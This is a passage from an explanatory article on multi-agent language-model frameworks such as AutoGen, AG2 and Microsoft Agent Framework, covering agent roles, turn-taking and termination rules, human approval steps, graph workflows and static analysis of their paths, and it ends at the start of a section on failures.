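# Multi-agent LLM frameworks such as AutoGen: design, reliability and the validation of content before delivery

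## Language-model agents and the frameworks that connect them

A multi-agent framework is a software library for building applications out of several language-model agents that exchange messages. In a typical application, one agent searches documents, another writes a draft and a third reviews it, while ordinary program code passes messages between them and ends the run. Microsoft's AutoGen, which appeared in August 2023, was among the first general libraries of this kind. Microsoft now directs new users to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, and two of AutoGen's original authors lead AG2, a separate project derived from it.

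### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model keeps no memory between calls, so when a user asks a follow-up question, the program that calls it has to send the earlier question and answer along with the new question.

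The simplest way to use a model is to call it once. Microsoft's *agent-framework 1.26.0* (2026), the Python package page for Agent Framework, includes a sample in which the program sends two messages and gets a haiku back. One message is the user's request for the poem. The other is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before anything from the user. In the sample it only tells the model to be a helpful assistant, but a system prompt can also set a job, a format or a list of prohibitions. It affects the model only as text, and a model sometimes fails to follow it.

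The context window is the largest amount of text that a model can process in one call. The system prompt, the conversation so far, any documents and the results of earlier actions must all fit inside it. A sample configuration that Microsoft (2026) published in June sets the limit at 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Long runs can exceed this limit, so frameworks shorten the history as they go. In a demonstration in *ag2 1.3.4* (Wang and Wu, 2026), the AG2 library condenses 18 recorded events into 3 by summarizing the older ones. Whatever the summary leaves out is missing from the model's next call, unless the program has stored it elsewhere and fetches it.

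A model by itself only generates text, and tool calls allow that text to have effects. The developer describes a function to the model by giving its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. The model can then respond with either an answer or a structured request to run the function. If it requests the function, the surrounding program runs the function, adds the result to the messages and calls the model again. Wang and Wu illustrate this with a function that returns the day of the week for a date. A user asks about 25 March 1995, the model generates a request containing that date, the program computes "Saturday", and the model puts the word into a sentence.

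Every such round trip requires another call to the model. In a Microsoft test, a job that totalled orders for many users took 27.8 seconds and used 6,890 tokens when the model requested its dozens of tool calls in the ordinary way. When the model instead wrote one short program that made all the calls, the job took 13.2 seconds and used 2,489 tokens.

An unreliable tool can also make an agent's answer unreliable. Another sample on Microsoft's installation page gives a model a weather function, and the printed answer is that Amsterdam is sunny with a high of 22°C. The function is a stand-in for a real service and picks the weather at random, so the answer repeats the tool's result correctly but contains no information about the actual weather in Amsterdam.

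An agent is a language model together with its instructions, a history of messages and, usually, tools that it can call. The AutoGen paper uses the word more broadly, for anything that can send and receive messages in the conversation, including a person or a program that doesn't use a language model.

### What a framework adds

A developer can assemble a team of agents with very little help. In one of Microsoft's samples, the program makes three calls in a row. It asks a writer agent for a slogan for an electric car, pastes the slogan into a request to a reviewer agent, and pastes the reviewer's comments into a second request to the writer.

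The copying becomes laborious when the number of steps depends on what the agents produce, when several agents work at the same time, or when a run lasts for hours and the machine restarts halfway. Frameworks supply the code for these cases. According to Microsoft's (2026) description at release, version 1.0 of Agent Framework connects to models from seven services, so developers can change the model without rewriting the application. It saves checkpoints from which an interrupted run can resume, and it includes ready-made patterns for the order in which agents take turns. Developers can also insert their own code, such as a content filter or a log, between the steps of an agent's work.

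Frameworks can also make a run wait for a person. In a sample by Wang and Wu, an agent drafts a school lesson plan and calls a publishing tool, which pauses to request an educator's approval. The tool publishes the plan only if the reply begins with "y". Because the pause is in the tool's code rather than the agent's instructions, the tool cannot publish a plan without a reply.

These mechanisms deliver messages, run functions and keep records, but they do not establish that what the agents write to one another is true.

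### AutoGen and its successors

AutoGen grew out of FLAML, a library for automating the tuning of machine-learning models. Wu, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research, Pennsylvania State University, the University of Washington and Xidian University presented it as a general framework in *AutoGen* (2023). Other groups were building teams of agents in the same year. CAMEL had two agents work through a task by role-play, one giving instructions as the user and the other carrying them out as the assistant. ChatDev and MetaGPT organized their agents like a software company, with roles such as programmer and tester. AutoGen let developers define the agents and the rules for how each should reply to the others, without prescribing particular roles or a type of work.

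A checking agent was part of AutoGen's design from early on. *AutoGen*, the Microsoft blog post that introduced the library, describes a team of agents that answers questions about supply chains by writing and running code. An agent named Commander takes the question, Writer produces the code, Safeguard checks that the code is safe, and Commander runs it. If something goes wrong, the cycle repeats. Microsoft reported that the system cut the number of manual interactions by a factor of three to ten, and that building it with AutoGen took less than a quarter of the coding effort. These figures measure labour saved, but not how often Safeguard was right.

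The project split in late 2024. Microsoft had begun to rewrite AutoGen around asynchronous messaging, which lets other work continue while an agent's message awaits a reply. The rewrite became version 0.4, which VentureBeat dates to January 2025, and it broke compatibility with existing applications. According to AgentWiki, a community reference site, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu copied version 0.2.34 in November 2024 and continued it as AG2 to preserve the older design. The earliest AG2 release on the package index is dated 13 November 2024 and names Wang and Wu as authors.

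AG2 has since replaced that older design too. Version 1.0, released on 27 July 2026, has a new kind of agent and a central hub that logs the traffic between agents. Code written for the old library does not run on it. According to AG2's *Release History*, the original code is called AG2 Classic and receives only critical and security fixes. Before releasing 1.0, the maintainers also marked an experimental module for removal. The module used a "critic" and a "quantifier" agent to generate criteria for judging an application and score it against them. The current line reached version 1.3.4 on 22 November 2026.

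Microsoft maintained two libraries with overlapping purposes, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. Semantic Kernel connected models to company software and had the monitoring and content moderation that large customers wanted. Microsoft combined the two in Agent Framework because, according to its launch post, developers kept asking for both in one package. It released a public preview in October 2025 and put AutoGen into maintenance mode at the same time. Microsoft told VentureBeat that AutoGen would get no new features but would "continue to receive bug fixes, security patches and stability updates". The commitment is weaker in the notice that now heads AutoGen's code repository, which describes the project as "community managed going forward".

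Microsoft announced Agent Framework 1.0 for Python and .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, on 3 April 2026, a day after uploading the package. New versions have followed every week or two. The latest legitimate Python release by the end of November was 1.26.0, from 12 November. For .NET, Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 1.28.0, from 6 November, with several changes that require developers to alter existing applications.

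Then, on 17 November, an attacker uploaded two counterfeit Python versions of Microsoft Agent Framework, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that both contained code that stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for two services that build and deploy software automatically. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) put the first upload at 20:35 UTC, and by 21:30 neither version was available. Anyone who had installed either version was exposed even without using the library, because the malicious file ran whenever Python started. Microsoft took the framework's code repository offline as a precaution, and on 25 November it still had no confirmed date for restoring it (Microsoft, 2026).

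The name "AutoGen" in a research paper can refer to different software. Experiments from 2023 or 2024 usually used the 0.2 line with models of the GPT-4 generation, and their failure rates do not necessarily apply to a team of agents built today on Agent Framework or AG2 1.3. Some of the problems these experiments exposed do not depend on the version, because they come from what the agents know and what the developer asked them to check.

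### Reasons for using several agents

Wu and colleagues gave three reasons to expect teams of agents to be useful, each based on a recent ability of language models. Models tuned for conversation could use feedback to improve an answer, so agents could criticize and correct one another. A single model showed different abilities under different prompts and settings, so a conversation between differently configured agents could combine those abilities. Models also did better on hard tasks that had been split into simpler ones, and a team can divide those simpler tasks among its agents.

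These are good reasons to think that a team can work, but weaker reasons to prefer a team to one agent. A single agent can also get feedback, for instance from a program that crashes, and work through a task one part at a time. The argument from different configurations comes closest to requiring more than one agent, but it assumes that new instructions change the same model's behavior enough to make consulting it twice worthwhile.

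The AutoGen paper's mathematics experiment is mixed evidence that conversation between agents improves results. AutoGen's two standard agents solved more problems than GPT-4 alone on a random sample of 120 from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. However, one of the agents mainly runs the code that the other writes, so the gain may come mostly from running code rather than from conversation. The pair also beat ChatGPT with Code Interpreter, which could run code too. This counts against that explanation but does not rule it out, because the two systems differed in their prompts and in many other ways. Multi-agent debate, in which several instances of a model argue over an answer, did worse than GPT-4 alone on the same problems.

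In a September 2026 post on Microsoft's Agent Framework blog, Tommaso Stocchi described a demonstration for a ski resort in which one agent advised visitors and consulted specialist agents on weather, safety, coaching and lift traffic. The arrangement worked, but Stocchi recommended moving the specialists' instructions into the advising agent and keeping only the data services separate, because not every specialist needed its own model.

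### A false statement in a finished report

Suppose a town council asks a team of agents for a short report on whether to keep its night bus. A research agent reads the operator's accounts and records the cost of the service as €420,000 a year, when that sum covers two years. A writing agent builds a paragraph around the figure, and a reviewing agent finds the paragraph clear and well organized. The program is set to stop once every agent has sent a message saying its work is complete. They all do, and the council receives a report that gives double the actual annual cost.

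To catch this error, a validator (any component that checks content before release) would have needed access to the accounts, an instruction to compare every figure with its source, and enough accuracy to notice the words "two years". Rereading the draft, however carefully, would probably not have exposed the error, because the paragraph is consistent and the figure is plausible. Comparing the draft with the research notes would not have exposed it either, since the notes contain the same mistake. If the program had asked a council officer to approve the text but shown them nothing else, the officer would have been no better placed than the reviewing agent.

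A mistake that a reviewer finds must also be corrected, and the revision can introduce a new one. The sample team in Microsoft's announcement of version 1.0 consists of a copywriter followed by a reviewer, and the run ends with the reviewer's comments, so no agent acts on them. In the car-slogan sample, the writer does revise. The brief was for a car that is "affordable and fun to drive", and the first slogan promised affordable adventure. In the sample output that Microsoft prints, the revised slogan promises a "Premium Feel", a claim that nothing in the brief supports and that the writer added after the only review.

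## Roles: what each agent is given to do

An agent's role consists of the instructions in its system prompt, the tools it can call, the information it receives and its authority. The information is everything the program puts into the model's context window, such as the task, earlier messages and documents. Authority is what the agent's output can cause without anyone else's approval, such as running code, sending a draft back or ending the run. A developer can change each of these four parts independently.

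The reviewing agent in the night-bus example had instructions to review the draft. It also had some authority, because the run could not end without its message. It had neither the operator's accounts nor a tool for opening them, and renaming it "chief auditor" would have changed only its instructions.

### Job titles and authority

ChatDev, which simulates a software company, gives its agents titles such as chief executive and tester. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reproduces the chief executive's prompt, which describes the agent as "an active decision-maker on users' demands and other key policy issues". The prompt also states that the agent's partner will give it instructions and that it must help. The title may influence the topics and tone of what the model writes, but whether the agent can overrule anyone depends on the code that determines whose message ends a discussion.

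In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatDev's chief product officer agent could end a conversation without the chief executive agent's agreement. When they changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say, ChatDev completed more tasks with the same model.

Developers can also set an agent's authority separately from its tools. In Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, a weather agent can check current conditions freely but needs a person's approval to get a detailed forecast. In the code, the functions for these two tasks differ in a single approval setting. When the model requests the detailed forecast, the run stops and returns the request instead of an answer. The surrounding program must then get the person's decision and pass it to a new run.

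One of the tutorial's examples fills in the approval automatically and includes a comment that developers should replace that line with actual user input. If they don't, the application will pass the approval step without input from a user.

A developer can also restrict an agent's tool calls according to their inputs. Microsoft's guide for developers moving from AutoGen includes a short function that checks each tool call before it runs and blocks any whose inputs contain the word "password". The function would still allow a call that contained a real password but not that word.

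### ConversableAgent, AssistantAgent and UserProxyAgent

In AutoGen's original design, developers built agents from one general class (a template in code) named ConversableAgent. Each agent keeps a record of the messages it sends and receives. Its replies can come from a language model, a person, a tool that executes code or calls a function, or a combination of these, depending on what the developer enables. According to Wu and colleagues, an agent that receives a message automatically replies to the sender unless a termination condition applies. Developers can also write their own reply functions, such as one that consults another agent before answering.

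The class has separate settings for the system message, the functions, code execution and human input. In AG2's version, an agent with no custom settings has the system message "You are a helpful AI Assistant." It has no functions, cannot execute code, and asks for human input only when the conversation is about to end.

AssistantAgent and UserProxyAgent are preconfigured versions of ConversableAgent. AssistantAgent uses a model, and its default system message includes instructions to fix code that produces an error and to write "TERMINATE" when the task is complete. UserProxyAgent represents the user and can ask a person for input, run code, or both. In the usual pairing, the assistant writes a program and sends it to the user proxy, which invites the person to reply. If the person enters nothing, the user proxy runs the program and returns the output, and the assistant continues from there.

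The user proxy can also work with no person present. According to AG2's reference page *UserProxyAgent*, the agent by default asks for human input after every message, has code execution switched on and does not use a model. Changing the human-input setting to "NEVER" removes the person and changes the agent's default description from "An attentive HUMAN user who can answer questions about the task" to that of a computer terminal that only runs scripts. Other agents, such as the manager of a group chat, use this description when choosing whom to call on. A custom description replaces the default whatever the human-input setting is, so a terminal could be described to other agents as a human.

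A message from the "user" in an AutoGen trace may be the output of a program. Such a message is evidence that code ran, but not that anyone read or approved the result.

### Agents in Microsoft Agent Framework

To create an agent in Agent Framework 1.0, a developer supplies a name, instructions and a connection to a model, and can add tools. The framework also supports agents that don't call a model themselves. A custom agent can be ordinary code that returns the same sentence every time, and a proxy agent can forward messages to an agent on another system. Microsoft derives all of these from a common base class so that an orchestrator can send messages to them in the same way.

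The new agents differ from AutoGen's mainly in how they handle conversation history. AutoGen's AssistantAgent stores its conversation, while the new Agent keeps nothing between calls unless the developer passes it a session, an object that holds the history. In an example from the migration guide, the program requests the sum of 2 and 2, then "that number times 10". The second answer is 40 if the calls share a session, but without one the model doesn't receive the first exchange, so it can't determine which number to multiply.

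A developer can also give an agent an extra function for a single request. The `Agent` class keeps using its tools until it can give a final answer, but `AssistantAgent` completes only one round of tool use unless the developer raises the limit.

The few lines that define an agent may therefore describe only part of its role. They contain its instructions and the tools it always has, but the information it receives depends on the session and the surrounding workflow. Its authority depends on approval settings and any checks the developer has added between steps. Microsoft's *Agents*, an introductory article for .NET developers, lists reasoning, tools and awareness of context as the components that make an agent more capable, but does not include authority.

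Microsoft advises developers to write an ordinary function instead of using an agent wherever a function can handle the task. In the night-bus team, a function could divide the two-year cost by two, once an earlier step had established that the figure covered two years.

### Four ways to divide the work

MetaGPT divides software development into stages. A product manager agent turns the user's request into requirements, an architect designs the system, engineers write the code and a tester checks it. *MetaGPT* (2023) bases this division on standard operating procedures, the routines that human organizations follow for recurring work. The agents exchange messages in fixed formats instead of conversing freely.

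*Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) reports that MetaGPT produces substantially less invented or incoherent content than teams without such constraints. The job titles may have contributed little, because MetaGPT also fixes the order of work and the form of the messages. Even when a fixed format ensures that the architect fills in every required field, the entries may be wrong.

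ChatDev also follows the stages of software development, but its agents work in pairs. *ChatDev* (2023) divides the process into design, coding and testing, and each phase into smaller subtasks. In every subtask, one agent acts as the instructor and the other as the assistant. The assistant can ask for more detail before it answers, which is meant to reduce invented content.

*Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven job titles, including designer and reviewer, and notes that an agent's role may change from phase to phase. Agents are assigned as instructor or assistant for each subtask, so a job title alone does not determine which agent directs the conversation.

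Cemri and colleagues built a team of agents that divides work by service in AppWorld, a test environment that simulates everyday applications such as e-mail, a music player and an online shop. Each service has its own agent, with access only to that service's documentation. A supervisor receives the user's request and communicates with the service agents one at a time. The supervisor also holds the user's personal details and login credentials, so service agents have to request them.

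This arrangement gives each agent less to read and keeps the user's credentials out of its context until the supervisor sends them. But it also makes the agents depend on communication. In one run, the agent for the phone service had documentation specifying the username format, and the supervisor had the login details. The phone agent did not mention the format, and the supervisor did not ask about it. The login failed repeatedly, and the task failed. A single agent with both the documentation and the credentials could still have made the mistake, but it could have avoided it without a message from another agent.

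Magentic-One, a 2024 Microsoft Research system, handles open-ended tasks that involve websites and files. It divides work mainly by the kind of action. An orchestrator plans the work and assigns steps to specialists: one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. Cemri and colleagues classify both this system and their AppWorld team as stars, meaning one central agent communicates with all the others. Microsoft's Agent Framework 1.0 includes the Magentic-One pattern, so developers can use it with their own specialists.

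### When two agents have almost the same role

The copywriter and reviewer in Microsoft's announcement of version 1.0 use the same connection to the same model, and neither has tools. Apart from their names, they differ only in their instructions. The copywriter is told to write "a single, punchy marketing sentence", and the reviewer is told to give brief feedback on the previous message. The reviewer has no information that the copywriter lacks, such as a product specification, a list of permitted claims or research on readers.

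If the instructions were the same too, the team would have two agents with one role, which can be useful. HyperAgent, another system that Cemri and colleagues studied, can run several copies of its Navigator agent to search different parts of a large codebase at the same time. The copies have the same specialty, but dividing the tasks among them saves time.

Whether one agent that writes and then reviews is equivalent to a writer and a separate reviewer depends on what the program sends to the model. If the program sends the reviewer the full conversation in which the writer produced the draft, and both agents use the same model and tools, the reviewer's call is almost the same as a second call to the writer with a new instruction at the end. Conversely, a developer can call a single Agent Framework agent twice without a session and include only the draft in the second call. The agent then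 reviews the draft without access to the conversation that produced it.

A second agent makes it convenient to separate information. For example, the developer can give the reviewer the operator's accounts and the draft but leave out the writer's explanation of why the figure is right. The developer can also make the review a required step in the program. A single agent prompted to write and then review may skip the review, but programming two separate calls to that agent would solve this problem without a second agent.

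In the AutoGen paper, separate Writer and Safeguard agents identified unsafe code better than one agent that did both jobs. Separation could have helped by giving each model call a simpler instruction, by changing what each call contained, or both. The result therefore supports separating the two jobs in that application, but it does not show that the number of agents caused the improvement.

### Experiments on the parts of a role

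Wu and colleagues tested whether an instruction could replace an agent in a chess application. In the full version, a board agent checked every proposed move against the rules and returned an error if the move was illegal, so the player had to propose another. In the reduced version, they removed the board agent and relied on the prompt "you should make sure both you and the opponent are making legal moves", and illegal moves disrupted the games.

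The prompt gave the players the same duty, but no way to check moves against the rules and no authority to refuse one. The experiment removed both together, so its results do not show which mattered more. A stronger model might break the rules less often with the same prompt, but it still could not block an opponent's illegal move unless the program gave it a way to do so.

Another of their experiments varied an instruction that triggered a tool. Two agents answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, using passages from a database. The assistant was told to reply "UPDATE CONTEXT" when the passages did not contain the answer, which caused the other agent to retrieve more text. For comparison, the researchers told the assistant to say "I don't know" instead. The additional retrieval contributed noticeably to the results. The instruction was useful only because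 the other agent's code was written to respond to that reply.

A pilot study of 12 hand-written tasks tested role-play wording in prompts that asked a model to choose which agent should speak next. A role-play prompt often led to more successes and fewer model calls than a prompt based only on the task. The study is weak evidence about role-play prompts in general because it used so few tasks, and choosing a speaker is a different job from writing or checking content.

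A fourth experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. One agent proposed actions and another carried them out, but they sometimes repeated the same mistake until they ran out of attempts. Wu and colleagues added a "grounding" agent. When errors began to recur, it supplied basic facts that the original two did not reliably use, such as the need to find and take an object before examining it. On 134 tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo, the three-agent version performed 15% better on average than the two-agent version. The experiment did not test the simpler option of putting these facts in the first agent's prompt, though they were short and general enough to fit there.

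## Control flow: who acts next and when the work stops

Control flow is the set of rules that determine which agent acts next, what triggers it and when the run ends. An agent's role does not specify when it acts. In the household experiment, the program called the grounding agent at the start of each task and again whenever the assistant proposed the same action three times in a row.

### Automatic reply

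In AutoGen's original design, agents reply automatically, so two agents can converse without a central program to direct them. As Wu and colleagues describe it, each agent has functions for sending messages, receiving them and producing an answer, the last of which is called `generate_reply`. Every incoming message triggers `generate_reply` until a termination condition ends the run.

`generate_reply` works through a list of reply functions in a fixed order. In AG2's *Generate Reply*, the check for termination and human input comes first, so an agent that meets a condition for stopping does so before it runs code or calls a model.

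Each agent applies its termination test to the messages it receives, not to those it writes. Microsoft's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents* demonstrates this with two comedian agents. Joe asks Cathy to tell a joke and then say "GOOD BYE". Joe's test looks for those words in incoming messages, so the conversation ends when Cathy's answer arrives. Joe's request contains the same words and would have ended the conversation before the joke if Cathy had the same test.

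Developers can also limit the number of turns in the whole conversation and the number of times in a row an agent can automatically answer the same sender. According to AG2, an agent checks the second limit when its next turn comes, not right after it replies.

When a stopping condition is met, the conversation ends at once if the agent's human-input setting is "NEVER". If the setting is "ALWAYS" or "TERMINATE", the program first prompts a person, who can let the conversation continue.

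### One run, from request to stop word

Suppose the town council wants to know the cost per passenger of its night bus and has a file that lists the cost and the number of passengers. The developer has switched off human input and set the user proxy to stop when an incoming message contains "TERMINATE".

The user proxy sends the question to the assistant, which writes a short Python program that divides the column "cost" by the column "passengers". The user proxy finds the code in the message and runs it. Python returns an error because the cost column is named "total_cost". The user proxy sends the error message back as its automatic reply, as AG2 describes. The assistant corrects the column name and sends a new version, which prints 7.0 when run. The assistant then reports a cost of €7 per passenger and adds "TERMINATE". The user proxy's test finds the word, and the run ends.

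The agents have repaired a real fault without human help. They could do this because the error message contained information from outside the model, namely that the file had no column named "cost".

But suppose the €420,000 in the file covers two years, while the 60,000 passengers are for one. The true cost is then €3.50 per passenger. The program still runs without an error, and the assistant's last message is the same. The stop word in that message shows only that the assistant has declared the task complete, and the termination test checks for the word without examining the answer.

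AutoGen's default instructions tell the assistant to verify its answer carefully, but the termination test cannot detect whether it has. In Wu and colleagues' own trials, one of AutoGen's three attempts at a number-theory problem produced a wrong answer from running code.

The order of the checks can also end a run too early. If the assistant puts its program and "TERMINATE" in the same message, the user proxy stops before running the program.

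### Group chat

With more than two agents, the rule "reply to the sender" no longer determines who should act next. AutoGen's group chat adds a manager that repeatedly chooses a speaker, collects that agent's reply and broadcasts it to all the other agents. Every agent, including any reviewer, therefore receives the same conversation.

The manager can call on agents in a fixed order or use a model to choose the next speaker. Wu and colleagues tested the second method in a 12-task pilot of role-play prompts. One task was to calculate how much a person would make by buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the past 30 days and selling them at the highest. The group had four members: a user proxy, an engineer that wrote code, a critic that reviewed it and an executor that ran it.

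The researchers compared this group with two alternatives. One was the same group with a task-based prompt, which combined the roles, the conversation so far and the next speaker's task. The other was an ordinary pair of assistant and user proxy. In each table cell, the first number is for GPT-3.5-turbo and the second is for GPT-4.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved, of 12 | Average model calls | Termination failures |
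|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and user proxy | 8 / 9 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 9 / 3 |
| Group chat, role-play prompt | 9 / 11 | 5.3 / 4.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Group chat, task-based prompt | 7 / 8 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

The role-play prompt solved two more tasks than the task-based prompt with one model and three more with the other, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues also credit the role-play prompt with fewer model calls. It used fewer than the pair, but the task-based prompt used the fewest.

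With GPT-3.5-turbo, the pair solved 8 of the 12 tasks but failed to terminate on 9, so it must have solved at least 5 tasks without stopping properly. A run can also end properly without finishing the task.

A fixed order removes the need to choose who acts next, but it does not show whether the discussion has achieved anything. In a sample by AG2, three agents take turns discussing whether every developer should learn the programming language Rust. After six turns the channel closes and the program records the reason as "round_robin_complete", which means only that the agents have taken the set number of turns.

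### Control by instructions and control by code

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways to control a conversation. Natural-language control uses instructions to a model, such as "fix the error" or "write TERMINATE when everything is done". Programming-language control uses ordinary code, such as a reply limit, a termination test or a rule for when to ask a person.

A model can apply instructions to situations that the developer did not foresee, but there is no guarantee that it will follow them. Wu and colleagues warn that a system needs other mechanisms for when it doesn't. Code can guarantee that a run stops after ten messages, or that one function always runs before another, but it can only act on what it can detect, such as a count, an elapsed time or a string of letters.

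Many applications combine control by code with control by the model. In one of AutoGen's demonstrations, a student works on mathematics problems with an assistant that can call a function named `ask_for_expert`. The model decides whether a problem needs an expert. If the model calls the function, code opens a conversation with the expert and returns the answer. However, the code can't ensure that the model calls the function when it should.

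AutoGen 0.4 offers a wider choice of termination conditions. Microsoft's *Termination* lists eight, including limits on messages, tokens and time, the appearance of a chosen word, and a stop button outside the run. A team checks them only after an agent finishes responding, so an agent that makes many tool calls within one response can run past a time limit.

Developers can join stopping conditions with "or" or "and". A run set to stop after ten messages or at the word "APPROVE" will end even if the critic never approves. If the developer joins them with "and", the run can continue indefinitely when the critic never approves.

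In Microsoft's example, one agent writes a haiku about the weather in Paris. A second agent, the critic, gives feedback and responds "APPROVE" once the writer has addressed it. The first run had a limit of three messages, counting the user's request, so it ended before the writer could respond to the criticism. When the team resumed, the writer revised the poem and the critic approved it. The three-message limit was still the only stopping condition, so the approval did not end the run, and the writer sent another message thanking the critic.

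The critic objected that the poem's first line, "Gentle rain whispers", was one syllable short of the five that a haiku requires, but the line has five. The writer replaced it with the critic's suggestion, which also has five, and the critic then approved the poem for following the traditional pattern. The termination rules worked as Microsoft had written them, even though the approval rested on a miscount.

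A condition that looks for a word also ignores the sentence around it. "I cannot APPROVE this yet" would end the run too.

### Event-driven messaging in AutoGen 0.4

With automatic reply, an agent answers as soon as it receives a message. This makes a two-agent conversation easy to program, but it gives a developer few places to observe or interrupt a larger one. Microsoft Research listed "limited debugging and intervention functionality" among the problems that led to AutoGen's redesign, in a blog post quoted in Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Revamps Fledgling AutoGen Framework for Agentic AI* (2025).

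AutoGen 0.4 adopted the actor model, an established way to organize programs that do many things at once. Each agent is an actor, a separate unit that does work when a message arrives and can then send its own messages. The framework's runtime carries messages between the agents. Bansal says in *AutoGen v0.4*, a talk for Microsoft Research, that this separates how messages are delivered from how agents handle them.

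In the night-bus team, for instance, the research agent could publish its figures as a message of a particular type. The writing agent and a logging program could both subscribe to that type, and neither would have to reply. Developers can also observe and control the agents through the runtime. Agents can run in different processes or use different programming languages.

Microsoft built a simpler layer on top for developers who didn't need this much freedom. Microsoft's *AutoGen reimagined* (2025) explains that this layer kept the assistant and user proxy and split the old group chat into two classes, one with a fixed speaking order and one in which a model selects the speaker. Microsoft later concluded that the lower layer was too complex for most users and that the upper one could be too limited for complex behavior. Agent Framework replaces both with a single kind of workflow.

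### Graph workflows, checkpoints and pauses

An Agent Framework workflow is a graph of executors connected by edges. Each executor can be an agent, an ordinary function or another workflow. Edges carry messages from one executor to the next. According to Microsoft, an edge can include a condition, so that a message's route depends on its contents.

AutoGen's experimental GraphFlow feature also used a graph, but its edges determined only who acted next, and every agent still received every message. In one of Microsoft's GraphFlow samples, a draft moves on to the editor if the reviewer's message contains "approve", so a message containing "disapprove" would also send it on. In Agent Framework, the edges determine which messages each agent receives. A developer can therefore send a validator the draft and the operator's accounts while keeping the writer's conversation out of its context.

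The routes are typed, which means that each executor declares the kind of data it accepts, such as text or an image. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* says that the framework, while building a workflow, checks that connected executors have compatible types and that a path leads from the start to every executor. It also checks for duplicate or invalid edges. A type can ensure that the writing agent receives a number for the annual cost, but not that the number covers one year, because €420,000 has the right type whatever period it covers.

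A workflow runs in rounds called supersteps. In each superstep, the framework collects the waiting messages, routes them to executors and runs those executors in parallel. It starts the next superstep only when they have all finished. If one branch of the night-bus workflow extracts a figure in seconds while another spends ten minutes reading passenger surveys, the first must wait for the second before it can check the figure. Microsoft's remedy is to combine both steps, the extraction and the check, in one executor.

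Microsoft gives predictability as one reason for this design and writes that a workflow always executes in the same order given the same input. That holds for the scheduling, but a model may answer the same request differently each time. If an edge depends on a reviewer's verdict, the same request can lead to immediate delivery in one run and a revision in the next.

The framework also saves checkpoints during the pause between supersteps. A checkpoint contains each executor's stored data, any data the executors share, the messages still waiting and the workflow's position. Resuming from a checkpoint restores all of this, including any wrong figures in the stored data. The run may also repeat work done since the last checkpoint, so an executor that sent an e-mail just before the failure could send it again unless the developer guards against that.

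A workflow can also pause for outside input. An executor sends a request, such as for approval, and continues when the answer arrives. In Microsoft's sample, a person receives the draft and the name of the agent that wrote it. Any answer other than "approved" produces a notice that revision is needed, and the workflow ends without returning the draft to the writer.

AutoGen 0.4 has a termination condition that ends a run when an agent hands over to the user, and the team can later continue from where it stopped. Microsoft's migration guide therefore slightly overstates the contrast when it describes such pauses as missing from AutoGen's teams. In Agent Framework, the wait is part of the workflow itself.

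By February 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that version 1.0's features were complete, the framework had ready-made patterns for running agents in sequence or at the same time, handing tasks from one agent to another, and holding a group chat, so developers don't have to draw every graph by hand. The migration guide lists the sequential pattern as the counterpart of AutoGen's round-robin chat. However, the sequential pattern stops after one pass through the agents, while three agents in a round-robin chat with a ten-message limit get about three turns each. A developer who relied on later turns for revision therefore has to build a revision loop into the new workflow.

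### What static analysis can prove

Because the graph exists before the run, a program can check its structure without executing the workflow or calling a model. This is called static analysis. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts workflow graphs from four frameworks, including AutoGen, and searches them for defects.

One of the tool's checks finds dead ends. In the paper's example, a workflow sorts incoming e-mail into urgent and normal. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal mail but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Tests with urgent mail would not expose the mistake. The tool finds it from the graph alone and prints the path that leads to the stuck step.

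The basic check for human review confirms only that the graph contains a human step somewhere, perhaps on a branch that most runs never take. An optional, stronger check tests whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human step. It removes all human steps from the graph and searches for a remaining path from the start to the sensitive tool. If there is none, every path to that tool in the original graph includes a human step.

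Likewise, if removing the validator leaves no path from start to exit, every run that finishes must have passed through the validator. Testing can't guarantee this, because it covers only the paths that the test runs take.

The proof holds only if the extracted graph matches the program and stays the same during the run. For LangGraph, another framework, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so a step with that name would count as human even if its code filled in the approval automatically. The tool can also raise false alarms when it checks rules about the order of steps, because it treats every branch as possible, including some that no run would take.

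A graph of who speaks after whom may also omit part of the control flow. The tool reported that a round-robin brainstorming team had no path to its exit. According to Xavier and colleagues, the extraction for AutoGen connects the exit only to agents that have no successor, and every agent in a round-robin team has one. A team that stops at a message limit could therefore appear never to stop.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate defects. Five had structural defects and ten had no human step. These results show that the tool can find such defects, but not how common they are in working applications.

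A proof can also establish a rule that differs from what the developer intended. In one form of rule that the tool accepts, once a first event occurs, a second must occur before the first can occur again. The researchers use this form for a rule named "Deploy approval", with deployment as the first event and approval as the second. A workflow that deploys software and asks for approval afterwards satisfies this rule. Under their definition, a workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval also satisfies it, because only a second deployment without approval in between would violate it.

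Even the right rule about paths does not check the content, and Xavier and colleagues explicitly exclude the truth of a model's output from what their tool can prove. The car-slogan sample would pass a check that every path includes the reviewer, even though the writer added an unsupported claim after the review. A stricter rule that no agent may change the text after the review would catch that addition.

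Checking the paths a draft can take doesn't show whether a reviewer approves bad text. One of Microsoft's sample workflows passes a paragraph on solar power from a writer to a reviewer to an editor. The reviewer is a placeholder function that approves any draft containing the word "solar". Static analysis could prove that every draft goes through this reviewer before reaching the editor, but the reviewer would still approve a draft that made false claims about solar power.

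## Failure: what goes wrong in teams of agents

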